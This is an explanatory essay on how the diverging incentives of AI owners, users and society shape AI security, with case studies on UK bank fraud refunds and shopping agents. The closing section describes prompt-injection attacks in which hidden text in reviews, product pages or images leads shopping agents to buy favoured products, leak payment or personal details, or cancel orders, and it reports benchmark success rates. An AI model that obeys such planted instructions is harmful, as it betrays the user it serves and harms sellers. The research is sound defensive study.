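# How the incentives of AI owners, users and society diverge, and how this shapes AI security design

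## Owners, users and society, and whom a system is secured against

AI security is the practice of protecting artificial intelligence systems, the data that passes through them and the people who depend on them. Much of it is ordinary computer security, such as keeping intruders out of servers, fixing flaws in code and watching for stolen passwords. But every security measure protects something against someone, and with AI the adversary is often the system's own user or owner rather than an intruder. A carmaker may want to stop drivers from disabling a camera that checks whether they are awake. A patient may want to stop the company behind a chatbot from reading what she told it about her illness. Which of these protections a company builds depends a good deal on who decides and who pays.

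The owner of an AI system is the company or body that controls it and earns from it. The British think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the trained neural network, from an AI system, which combines the model with a user interface, data feeds and safety filters for a particular purpose. Two companies often share the owner's role. The developer trains the model, and the operator deploys it in its own product and writes its standing instructions. A travel agency with a chatbot on its booking page is an operator, and it probably rents the model from a developer that knows nothing about the agency's customers. The user is the person who gives the system a task or relies on its output.

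Society is harder to define because it includes the owners and users too. The clearest examples are third parties, people who are affected by a system but neither own nor use it, such as a cyclist beside a partly automated car or someone whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image editor. Third parties have no account they can close, and they usually have no contract to enforce.

### What security protects, and from whom

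Before choosing defences, a security engineer writes a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, against whom, and what that adversary can do. There are usually three properties to protect. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data. Integrity means data and outputs are correct and nobody has improperly altered them. Availability means the system works when people need it.

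Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, a talk to a security conference, ranks integrity as the most important security property for AI. Schneier argues that an adversary will want to manipulate an AI system's output, and will settle for eavesdropping or disruption only if that fails. Integrity attacks include putting stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, and prompt injection, in which someone diverts an AI system from its task by hiding instructions in content it reads. Schneier defines integrity more broadly than many engineers would, to include honest mistakes and a manufacturer's manipulation of its own product, such as a carmaker tampering with its cars' odometers. Under this definition, a chatbot that steers a customer to a worse hotel because that hotel paid for the recommendation has an integrity problem caused by its owner. The narrower definition would count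 the chatbot as secure, because nobody broke into it.

An adversary's options depend partly on how companies package their models. Most commercial assistants run with a system prompt, standing instructions from the developer or operator that the user usually does not see. Models also differ in whether the developer publishes their weights, the numbers that training produces. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

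Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts all the parties into one threat model. It lists five "mutually suspicious" actors: the provider that supplies and runs the model, the sources of its training data, the customers who use it, external data such as a document a user wants summarised, and the external systems the model contacts to get information or carry out actions. Any of them can cause trouble. For example, a provider can misuse what people send it or return false answers, a customer can try to get help with a crime, and a stranger's email can carry an injected instruction that makes an email assistant leak the inbox. Rescorla's "customers" include both operators and users, who may not trust each other either.

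Even an ordinary product involves several of these parties. In Rescorla's example, software records a medical visit and adds the transcript to the patient's electronic health record. The parties are the patient, the health care provider, a transcription company, the model's developer and the company that runs the records system. A leak would hurt the patient most, but the patient has no relationship with the transcription company, which the health care provider chose.

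### Who bears the loss

Anderson and Moore described the same gap in *The Economics of Information Security* in 2006. Hospital directors and insurers buy medical records systems, and their interests in cost control and research fit poorly with patients' interest in privacy. Drawing on many similar results, Anderson and Moore argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one harmed by a failure.

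Incentives diverge partly because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the person who decides. Anderson and Moore give the example of a consumer in 2000 who might well have spent $20 on antivirus software to protect their hard disk from being wiped, but not to stop their computer from being used in an attack on Microsoft's website. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, gives the example of sexual images made without consent. The harm to the victims is not part of the cost of developing the tool.

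Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. British banks that could blame their customers for disputed cash-machine withdrawals grew careless about fraud, and an AI company whose users bear the losses from its wrong answers faces the same temptation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern across the industry. It reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated, on scales of one to five, how vulnerable various groups are to 24 kinds of AI risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with them. Users and affected members of the public scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility but typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability, and their exposure came from lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage, while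 the direct harms fell on others. The gap in vulnerability scores is not enormous, and these opinions about who would suffer don't establish that any developer has taken less care.

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), their interests differ, and the principal cannot fully observe the agent. Economists developed the idea to study employers and employees, and shareholders and managers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies it to AI agents, systems that take actions such as buying on a user's behalf. If the company that deploys an agent gives it secret instructions that conflict with the user's, the agent may violate the duty of loyalty that the law places on human agents. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) adds that an AI system rarely has just one principal. Developers,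 users, regulators and affected people all have claims on it, so a system can work well and transparently and still serve one of them in ways that harm the rest. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve it.

These problems get worse when one side knows more than the other. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with the economist George Akerlof's standard example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart and might offer $1,500. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Software buyers similarly can't see how secure a product is, so they won't pay extra for security. AI buyers also know less than the developer, since outsiders mostly can't find out which data it trained on, what safety problems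 came up or how the model scored on internal tests.

### A fix that the owner declines

Suppose an AI system has a flaw with a 10% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000. A fix costs 30,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2%. The expected annual loss falls from 100,000 to 20,000, so the fix saves 80,000 a year and leaves everyone taken together 50,000 better off. An owner who bears the whole loss will buy the fix.

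If the owner bears a tenth of the loss and users and third parties bear the rest, the fix saves the owner 8,000 a year but still costs 30,000. A profit-seeking owner therefore declines it. Users and third parties continue to face an expected loss of 90,000 a year, which the fix would have cut to 18,000.

Call the owner's share of the loss *s*. The owner gains *s* × 80,000 and pays 30,000, so the fix is worth buying only if

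*s* ≥ 30,000 / 80,000 = 0.375.

The owner has to bear at least 37.5% of the loss to make the right choice, so an owner's interests don't need to match everyone else's perfectly. How closely they need to match depends on the fix. If the fix cost only 5,000 a year, the owner who bears a tenth of the loss would buy it too.

The same calculation gives the size of a remedy. A fine of 275,000 each time the loss occurs would raise this owner's stake from 100,000 to 375,000, just enough to justify the fix. Losing 275,000 of future business would have the same effect, if customers leave after a failure. A regulator could also require the fix. Or the people at risk could offer the owner the missing 22,000 a year, since the fix is worth 72,000 to them, but they would want to know that the owner had installed it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), from the Bank of Canada, models this last problem.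 In the model, clients cannot observe how much a firm spends on security, and firms spend too little. Either a legal minimum or a law that moves losses from clients to firms raises spending to the best level attainable under those conditions.

Real security spending is seldom a single yes-or-no purchase. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, treats it as a quantity with diminishing returns, in a model where one developer sells access to several competing operators. The operators bear the cost of accidents, for example when a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation. An operator's cost per unit of output is

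*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^*β*,

where *n* is the amount of safety training, *b* is the penalty for lacking it, *β* measures how quickly training helps, and *a* is what remains with a perfectly trained model. The curve has the same mathematical form as one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for security breaches, in a well-known model of how much a firm should spend on preventing them. From it Tsoy derives the level of training that an operator wants, which rises with *b* to the power 1/(1 + *β*). Take *β* = 1 and let the operator bear a tenth of the penalty where it used to bear all of it. It then wants about 32% as much safety training as before (the square root of a tenth). So an owner who escapes most of the loss doesn't necessarily abandon security. It may just buy a good deal less.

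### Whom an assistant favours

Lost money is only one way for interests to part. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, offer a more general map. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, itself a developer. They treat alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and people's goals and values, as a relation between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and they count six ways for that to happen:

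- the assistant's own goals win out over the user's, for instance through manipulation;
- the assistant's goals win out over society's, for instance when that manipulation spreads misinformation;
- the user gains at society's expense, for instance by using the technology to dominate others;
- the developer gains at the user's expense;
- the developer gains at society's expense, for instance by creating undue risk;
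- society gains at the user's expense, when limits on the user's freedom go too far for the sake of a goal such as national security.

The system can also fail in two ways that benefit nobody. It may break and hurt the user, or it may cause social harm, such as unfair treatment.

Gabriel and colleagues deliberately omit from the list the case where the user gains at the developer's expense. A system with strong privacy protections, for example, might please users but deny the developer valuable information. They argue that such a system could be aligned in every sense that matters morally and still not be commercially viable. This case is awkward for security design because the owner can have the least reason to build the protection that users might want most.

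The word "disproportionately" matters because every filter restrains some users for someone else's sake, and every profitable company takes something from its customers. Gabriel and colleagues would let principles that emerge from a fair public process determine what counts as disproportionate. No such process has taken place for most products, so their framework is more useful for classifying conflicts than for resolving them.

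Schneier argues that people use internet services as if the services worked for them, but that these services are "double agents" that also work secretly for their corporate owners. He says AI will make this worse. Conversation encourages people to treat the system as a friend and makes it easier to hide an agenda, such as when a chatbot recommends an airline because the airline paid for it. People will often have no real alternative to a powerful company's system. A personal assistant also needs more intimate knowledge of its user than a search engine does.

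This extrapolates from the past twenty years of the internet, where, as Schneier puts it, surveillance and manipulation are the business models. The extrapolation seems weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions, since its owner loses money when a dissatisfied customer leaves. But subscribers can't see whether the owner also takes a commission, and they won't leave over one they never find out about.

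### Ally or adversary

When the user is an ally, user and owner want the same outcome, and the threat comes from elsewhere, such as a thief or a malicious web page. The design can then give the user information and control through warnings, confirmation requests and permission settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, takes this approach in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It wants users to set permissions as they see fit, because they differ in skill and tolerance of risk. It also points out that each actor controls only some layers of an agent's security. For example, a user can refuse an agent access to a bank account but can't retrain the agent's model.

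When a system is secured against its own user, warnings achieve little, and settings the user can change offer a way around the rules. The owner instead enforces its rules on servers the user can't reach, builds devices that resist tampering, and keeps some of the rules secret. For models that run on the developer's machines, Rescorla describes two main techniques: training the model to refuse certain requests, and running separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Both are imperfect, and they depend on the owner controlling the machine, because the user of an open-weight model can leave out the filters and reverse some of the training. Secrecy is even weaker. Outsiders have extracted the system prompts of many products, and Rescorla cites advice from OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance, that developers should neither count on a system prompt staying secret nor use it as a security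 control. A secret prompt also hides the operator's rules from honest users, who may have a good claim to know them.

Securing a system against its users can also enrich someone other than the party who asked for it. Anderson and Moore describe how record companies pressed for years for digital rights management, technology that restricts what customers can do with the music they buy. In January 2005 the economist Hal Varian predicted that stronger restrictions would help the makers of computer platforms more than the music industry. The industry scoffed at this, but by the end of that year music publishers were protesting that Apple took too large a share of online sales. Anderson and Moore find that platform companies often neglect security while they are winning a market, then add too much of it to lock their customers in.

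A user who needs protection from a system's owner needs more than the owner's promises. Rescorla writes that people have no real way to verify what happens to their data once they have sent it to a hosted service. Encryption can stop an owner from reading stored data, but a model normally needs the unencrypted question to answer it. Remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a distant computer is running, is a partial solution, and Apple and Meta both run some of their AI in systems that offer it. Rescorla sees two limits. The proof cannot establish that the model answers correctly, and most commercial versions do not withstand an attacker with access to the hardware, which the owner of a data centre has. Running a model on one's own machine keeps the data there, but nobody can inspect a model's weights and tell whether its developer built in something malicious. The remaining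 protections are independent verification and law. Schneier calls for transparency rules, minimum security standards and penalties large enough to matter, all aimed at the companies rather than the AI systems.

Protecting society from a system's users conflicts with protecting those users from its owner. To filter a criminal's requests, the owner has to process everyone's requests in readable form. If users encrypt their requests so that the owner can't read them, the filter can't work. A company can therefore give a sincere safety reason for a design that also lets it collect data.

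The owner usually writes the threat model and has good reason to list hackers and abusive customers, but little reason to list itself. If incentives explain security designs, defences against outsiders should be strongest where the owner bears the loss, and defences against users should be strongest where users threaten the owner's revenue or legal position. Defences against the owner should be rare unless the law requires them or customers will pay for them. An owner that secured a system against itself without a legal or financial reason would be evidence against this explanation.

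### What pulls the interests together

Owners do lose something when they treat people badly, most plainly when those people are paying customers. In Tsoy's model, the developer bears none of the cost of accidents but still gains from a safer AI model, because operators will pay higher fees for it. Competition between operators also generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. But the developer may invest too little in safety, because bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the benefit it creates. Fiercer competition can also reduce total safety spending by cutting the profits that fund it. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

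The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more pessimistic about competition, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. This is compatible with Tsoy's account, in which operators pay for their accidents, so a safer product is cheaper to run. When the harm falls on other people or appears only years later, competition rewards speed instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by researchers from many countries, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If so, companies often had the fix and did not use it, as in the arithmetic above.

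Reputation is harder to judge. Schneier thinks that it works between people who know one another and that large societies have to rely on laws and security technology. Yet Schneier's example of such technology is Uber, where drivers and passengers who have never met compete for star ratings, which looks a lot like reputation on a very large scale. Rescorla observes that many big platforms have stricter content rules than the law requires, and that Apple's and Google's app stores restrict pornographic apps. But people can only punish a company for what they notice, and a slightly worse hotel recommendation is harder to notice than an obscene picture on a public website.

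These incentives protect third parties least. A subscriber can cancel and an operator can switch developers, but the cyclist and the person in the photograph pay nobody, so they have no payments to withdraw. Their protection depends on the law, or on customers who care how a company treats strangers.

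## Bank fraud detection: what happens when the bank must pay for the loss

A bank and its customers both want the bank's fraud detection system to be secure and accurate, and both face the same adversary, a criminal after the customer's money. But how much the bank spends on detection, and how many honest payments it interrupts, depends partly on who pays when a fraud gets through. The law usually determines who pays, and it has varied between countries and over time, so banking offers unusually good evidence on whether liability changes security.

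### Disputed cash withdrawals

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), compared how four countries treated customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

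The spending result differs from the earlier example of a fix that the owner declines, where an owner who bears more of the loss spends more. Anderson attributes the result to the American banks spending their money more effectively, so liability may change what a bank buys as well as how much. A bank that wins nearly every dispute also has little reason to find out which withdrawals were fraudulent, which probably made it harder for the European banks to spend well. However, these countries differed in other ways, and Anderson's comparison includes no figures for fraud or spending.

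### How a model scores a payment

Banks now use machine learning to screen payments before the money leaves. A bank trains a model on past payments, each labelled as genuine or as later reported fraud. When a customer enters a new payment, the model computes a score, which can be read as the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The score is based on details such as the amount, whether the customer has paid the recipient before, how old the receiving account is, and whether the customer is using the app as they normally do. The bank holds any payment that scores above a threshold it has set, usually to warn or question the customer.

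The hardest frauds to catch are those in which the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, which British banks call authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The real customer supplies the password or fingerprint, so the model has to detect that the customer is being deceived. Until the victim reports the scam, the bank's records label the payment as genuine. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to evidence in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

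### Where the bank sets the threshold

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are scams worth £1,000 each. Holding a genuine payment costs the bank £10 in staff time and lost goodwill. For simplicity, suppose also that the scores are accurate, that holding a scam always stops it, and that the cost of holding a scam is too small to count. The table shows the bank's total cost if it has to refund all, half or a tenth of victims' losses.

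| Bank holds payments scoring above | Scams missed | Genuine payments held | Cost if it refunds all | Cost if it refunds half | Cost if it refunds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No holds | 100 | 0 | £100,000 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% | 60 | 120 | £61,200 | £31,200 | **£7,200** |
| 2% | 30 | 840 | £38,400 | **£23,400** | £11,400 |
| 1% | 15 | 1,825 | **£33,250** | £25,750 | £19,750 |

A bank that refunds a tenth of scam losses keeps its costs lowest with the 10% threshold and misses 60 scams. If it must refund all losses, its cheapest threshold is 1% and it misses 15, although the model is no more accurate.

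The general rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is a scam, *L* the amount at stake, *s* the bank's share of the loss and *c* the cost of holding a genuine payment. Holding the payment is worthwhile for the bank if

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which means that *p* has to exceed *c* / (*c* + *sL*). With the numbers above, that threshold is about 1% when the bank bears the whole loss, 2% when it bears half and 9% when it bears a tenth. A bank that bears none of it would never hold a payment, unless it cared about its customers or its reputation.

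As the bank lowers the threshold, it has to hold more genuine payments to stop each additional scam. Lowering it from 10% to 2% stops 30 more scams and holds 720 more genuine payments, or 24 for each scam. Lowering it again to 1% stops another 15 scams and holds another 985 genuine payments, or about 66 for each. A better model would hold fewer genuine payments for each scam it stopped, and liability gives the bank a reason to pay for one.

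### The British refund rule

Before October 2024, British victims of APP fraud relied mainly on a voluntary code. Many large banks had signed it, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of what their customers lost. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own guarantee. On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment networks, made refunds compulsory for payments over Faster Payments, the network that carries most bank transfers. The Bank of England made a similar rule for CHAPS, which handles large and urgent payments.

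The customer's bank must normally refund an eligible victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the money then bears half the cost. This was the biggest change for many firms, because receiving banks had generally paid nothing. They now have a reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money and move it on. The split also leaves the sending bank with only half of the loss it could prevent, so its cheapest threshold in the example would be 2% rather than 1%.

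The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments for unlawful purposes and ordinary disputes with a seller about quality or delivery. It also excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless the customer did not really control the receiving account. Victims must claim within 13 months.

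A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who was not cautious enough, for example because they ignored a specific warning or failed to report the scam promptly. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The bank is the first to judge both caution and vulnerability, and firms' judgements vary widely. One firm in Frontier Economics' data rejected over 25% of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none. Firms identified a vulnerable customer in anywhere from 2% to 38% of claims. Customers can complain to an ombudsman, but the bank's discretion over refunds still gives it some control over its share of the loss.

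### Refunds rose, and the loss figures disagree

The latest official refund figures come from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) and cover the rule's first 18 months, to 31 March 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were in scope for a refund. Firms refunded £316m, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable scams.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts more kinds of payment, including international transfers and those from larger businesses. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts APP losses in 2025 at £576.4m, up 19% on 2024, in 248,070 cases. Victims got back £354.3m, about 61%, compared with 56% the year before. UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) put losses in the first half of 2026 at £316m, up 22% on a year earlier, in 138,345 cases. Victims recovered £205.7m of this, or 65%. The £316m loss matches the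 regulator's refund total by coincidence.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the regulator commissioned to evaluate the rule, found that the value of APP scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73m a year. Frontier and UK Finance disagree mainly because they date scams differently. Frontier used the day the customer paid, whereas UK Finance uses the day the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 total includes scams from before the rule began. To compare periods fairly, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objected that this undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often discover much later.

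Frontier's method is better for judging the rule's first year, but it cannot show whether the fall lasted. Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the 2026 figures. Cases rose by 25%, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods or services that never arrive. Most victims presumably notice fairly soon. In Frontier's own data, scam payments also became more frequent again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in lower-value scams.

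### What the rule can take credit for

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes a fall of nearly 35,000 scams to the reimbursement rule. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the regulator, was more cautious. It concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall in fraud, but that nobody could measure exactly how much, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group.

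The best evidence for the rule comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some not at all. Firms outside the old code, many of which faced a large new liability, were also more likely to report major changes to their controls. At one of them, the chief executive led a review that produced new machine-learning models, a system for holding risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm said the refund rule was the main reason for that investment, and its losses were around 50% below its forecast.

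Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway. Firms with unusually high fraud have the most room to improve, and an extreme year often precedes a more normal one. More firms also began checking that a payee's name matched the account. But fraud might have grown without the rule, as online payments increased and criminals used AI more. In that case, the rule's benefit was larger than the measured fall.

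Criminals could also move to payments the rule does not cover. After several fairly stable years, international APP losses from personal accounts rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59m to £153m, though that growth began before the rule. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp rise in scams that use transfers within a single bank, which the rule does not cover.

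These shifts affect whether the rule was worth its cost. Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44m to £56m a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73m fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m. Adding a likely £18m fall in scams not yet reported, and attributing the whole £39m rise in international fraud to the rule, changes the range to between a £4m loss and an £8m gain. Frontier still thinks a net benefit is likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. The result for victims is clearer, as firms refunded 65% of all confirmed losses after the rule, up from 54%. Firms' total refund bill stayed about the same because there was less fraud to refund.

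Frontier also evaluated reputation as an incentive. From October 2023 the regulator published comparisons of the 14 largest banking groups on fraud and refunds. Having to pay refunds had a much clearer effect than this publicity. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier found little sign that publication drove investment or that customers left the worst performers.

### Careless customers

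The standard objection to compulsory refunds is moral hazard. If the bank covers the loss, customers may ignore warnings, and some may falsely claim to have been scammed. The excess and the caution exception are meant to discourage this.

So far there is little sign of either problem. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms rejected 3% of claims for insufficient caution over the 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. In Frontier's data, firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as invented scams. But rejections are a poor measure of carelessness, because firms told Frontier that the caution exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been reckless. A few firms also suspected more false claims than they could prove.

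A survey in January 2025 gives a better reason to doubt that the rule had made people careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about it, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a protection they have never heard of. Behaviour could change as awareness grows, however, so the finding may not hold in later years. People also still have reasons to be careful when refunds are available, because a victim may lose the excess, spend days on a claim and feel ashamed of having been fooled.

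Moral hazard may be more serious among companies that owe no refunds. In 2025, 66% of the APP cases in a sample that UK Finance analysed began online and 17% began with a call or text. Online platforms can earn advertising money from scammers without contributing to refunds. UK Finance wants platforms and telecoms companies to help pay for prevention. It represents the banks that currently pay, but it is applying the same argument that justified making them liable, since a platform can remove a fraudulent advert before any bank sees a payment.

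### Customers whose payments are held

A refund rule makes the bank pay for missed scams but leaves honest customers with much of the cost of false alarms. Suppose each held payment in the example costs the customer £15 in delay and worry, on top of the bank's £10. A bank that refunds everything still chooses the 1% threshold, because it ignores the £15. The 2% threshold has the lower total cost for bank and customers together, at £51,000 compared with £60,625 for the 1% threshold. Full liability can therefore make a bank too cautious, unless it loses money when customers complain about delays or leave.

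Frontier Economics found that friction increased after the rule took effect, mainly for payments and customers that banks considered risky, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges and accounts suspected of handling stolen money. It found little evidence of serious harm to customers generally, and the use of Faster Payments continued to grow. The regulator had estimated beforehand that friction and delay would cost £6m to £25m a year. Frontier did not estimate this cost, so its net benefit figure excludes it.

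Customers may also lose their accounts, which is worse than waiting for a payment. Receiving banks now pay half of each refund, so they have a reason to close accounts that look like mule accounts and to turn away applicants they suspect. Some of these people will be innocent. Firms and other groups told Frontier that banks might stop serving riskier customers, but Frontier could not value the harm to people who struggle to get banking services. Someone whose bank wrongly suspects them may lose access to their wages, and the refund rule does not compensate them.

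### American law treats deceived customers differently

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 puts the burden of proof on the bank when a customer denies authorising an electronic payment. It also limits the customer's loss, generally to $50 if the customer promptly reports a stolen card. But these protections cover only unauthorised transfers, meaning those that someone else initiates without the customer's permission. The bank generally has to refund a payment that a criminal makes after tricking the customer into revealing a passcode, but the Act gives no right to a refund if the criminal tricks the customer into making the payment themselves.

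Some American victims do get their money back. Since 2023, Zelle, a payment network that large banks own, has required its members to refund certain scams in which the criminal impersonates a bank, business or government agency. This is the network's own rule, so it is closer to Britain's old voluntary code than to the present British law. For payments that the customer authorised, British banks now have a stronger legal reason than American banks to stop fraud, which reverses Anderson's comparison. In terms of the example, an American bank has reason to use a low threshold for suspected account theft and a much higher one for a customer who may be acting under a scammer's instructions.

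### Product liability for software in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is much broader than the British rule, which deals with one kind of loss in one industry. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's own device or over the internet. An injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer cannot use a contract to escape liability.

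The claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This could be very hard to prove about an AI model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the developer does not comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

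People can claim compensation under the directive for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own.

The directive's exclusion of financial loss matters for fraud detection because banks often buy their detection tools. Of the 23 British firms that described their controls to Frontier, 12 used tools from outside companies. If an EU bank's tool missed a scam, the customer could not use the directive to recover the stolen money from the tool's developer. The customer would have to claim under payment law, a contract or some other national law.

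## Shopping agents: the user's assistant on someone else's website

A shopping agent is an AI agent that searches for, compares and buys products. The user wants it to be secure and accurate, and so does the company that supplies it, because few people will keep an assistant that buys the wrong things. But the agent works on someone else's website, and strangers wrote much of what it reads there. Some of those strangers want to take control of the agent, and the website's owner may want to keep it out.

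### Instructions hidden in a product page

The main threat from outsiders is prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to buy a particular brand. Attackers can add one without hacking the shopping site, because shops let the public post reviews and sellers describe their own products.

The attack works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe the process formally. At step *t* the agent has a history

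*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ},

where *x* is the user's request, each *o* is a page the agent has observed and each *a* is an action it has taken. It computes its next action from the whole history. A review is part of some *o*, so it enters the same calculation as *x*, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that *x* will win.

Older software separates commands from data more clearly. A program that stores customers' names can treat anything typed in the name field as data, because a programmer fixed the program's commands in advance. Developers of language models mark which text came from the user and train the model to give it priority, but training only makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction. An agent also can't ignore every stranger's instruction, because to buy a shirt it has to follow instructions on the shop's page such as "Choose a size before adding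 to basket".

### Attacks that leave the errand intact

Wang, Li and colleagues built StakeBench, a set of 264 test attacks in a mock online shop with working search, checkout and order management. The attacks cover 12 kinds of harm. Four kinds affect users (such as unwanted purchases and leaked payment details), four affect sellers (such as distorted ratings and malicious cancellations) and four affect the platform (such as skipped checkout procedures). In 156 of the attacks, the attacker can write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could. In the other 108, included as a harsher test for comparison, the attacker alters the user's own request.

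The researchers tested two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every case three times on each combination, for 3,168 runs in total. The table shows the results for instructions hidden in web content.

| Agent program | Model | Attack succeeded | User's errand disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
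| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

Attacks that altered the user's request succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate of hidden instructions by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. A company that uses another company's model therefore can't judge its product's security from tests of the model alone.

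In runs with attacks aimed at the user, the attack succeeded about half the time, but the user's errand was disrupted only about 19% of the time. Even if every disrupted errand coincided with a successful attack, the attack succeeded and the errand was completed normally in at least 31% of runs. In those cases, a shopper gets the headphones they wanted and has no obvious reason to suspect that the agent also passed on their address. The bank in the previous section eventually hears from most victims, but an agent's developer may never hear from this shopper and would probably record the errand as a success.

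The attack succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when the attacker's product belonged to the category the user was shopping for, compared with about 30% when it came from another category. These same-category purchases were also the hardest to spot. Attackers can also use images. In a small experiment with three packs of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims to one product's image raised the rate at which agents chose it from 10% to 77%.

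Sellers did worse than users, with attacks aimed at them succeeding in 57% to 60% of runs. A seller whose orders an agent cancels has no contract with the agent's developer. Wang and colleagues also find that most attacks harm the platform, but this is partly because they had labelled in advance every attack on a user or seller as also undermining the platform's rules or authority.

Better agents will not necessarily be safer, because an agent that gets lost less often will encounter more attacks. In StakeBench, one attack succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent started from the shop's homepage and in 97% when it started at the hidden instruction, apparently because agents starting from the homepage often failed before reaching the instruction. However, StakeBench uses only one mock shop, tests no defences, and covers two models from 2025.

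### Newer models and greedy forms

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models released between August 2025 and August 2026. Each acted for a simulated user in tasks such as reserving a flight or ordering a laptop. To succeed, an agent had to place the right order, share only the details the service needed, get consent where the user required it, stay within its spending authority and report truthfully. The best model, a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, did all of this in 82% of scenarios, and the worst in 2%.

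Some scenarios included a review with instructions for AI assistants to put personal details in a notes field. The provider received a requested detail in 41% of attempts with the review, compared with 0.7% without it. So newer models remain vulnerable, although the strongest closed models, which Liu did not test, may be less so.

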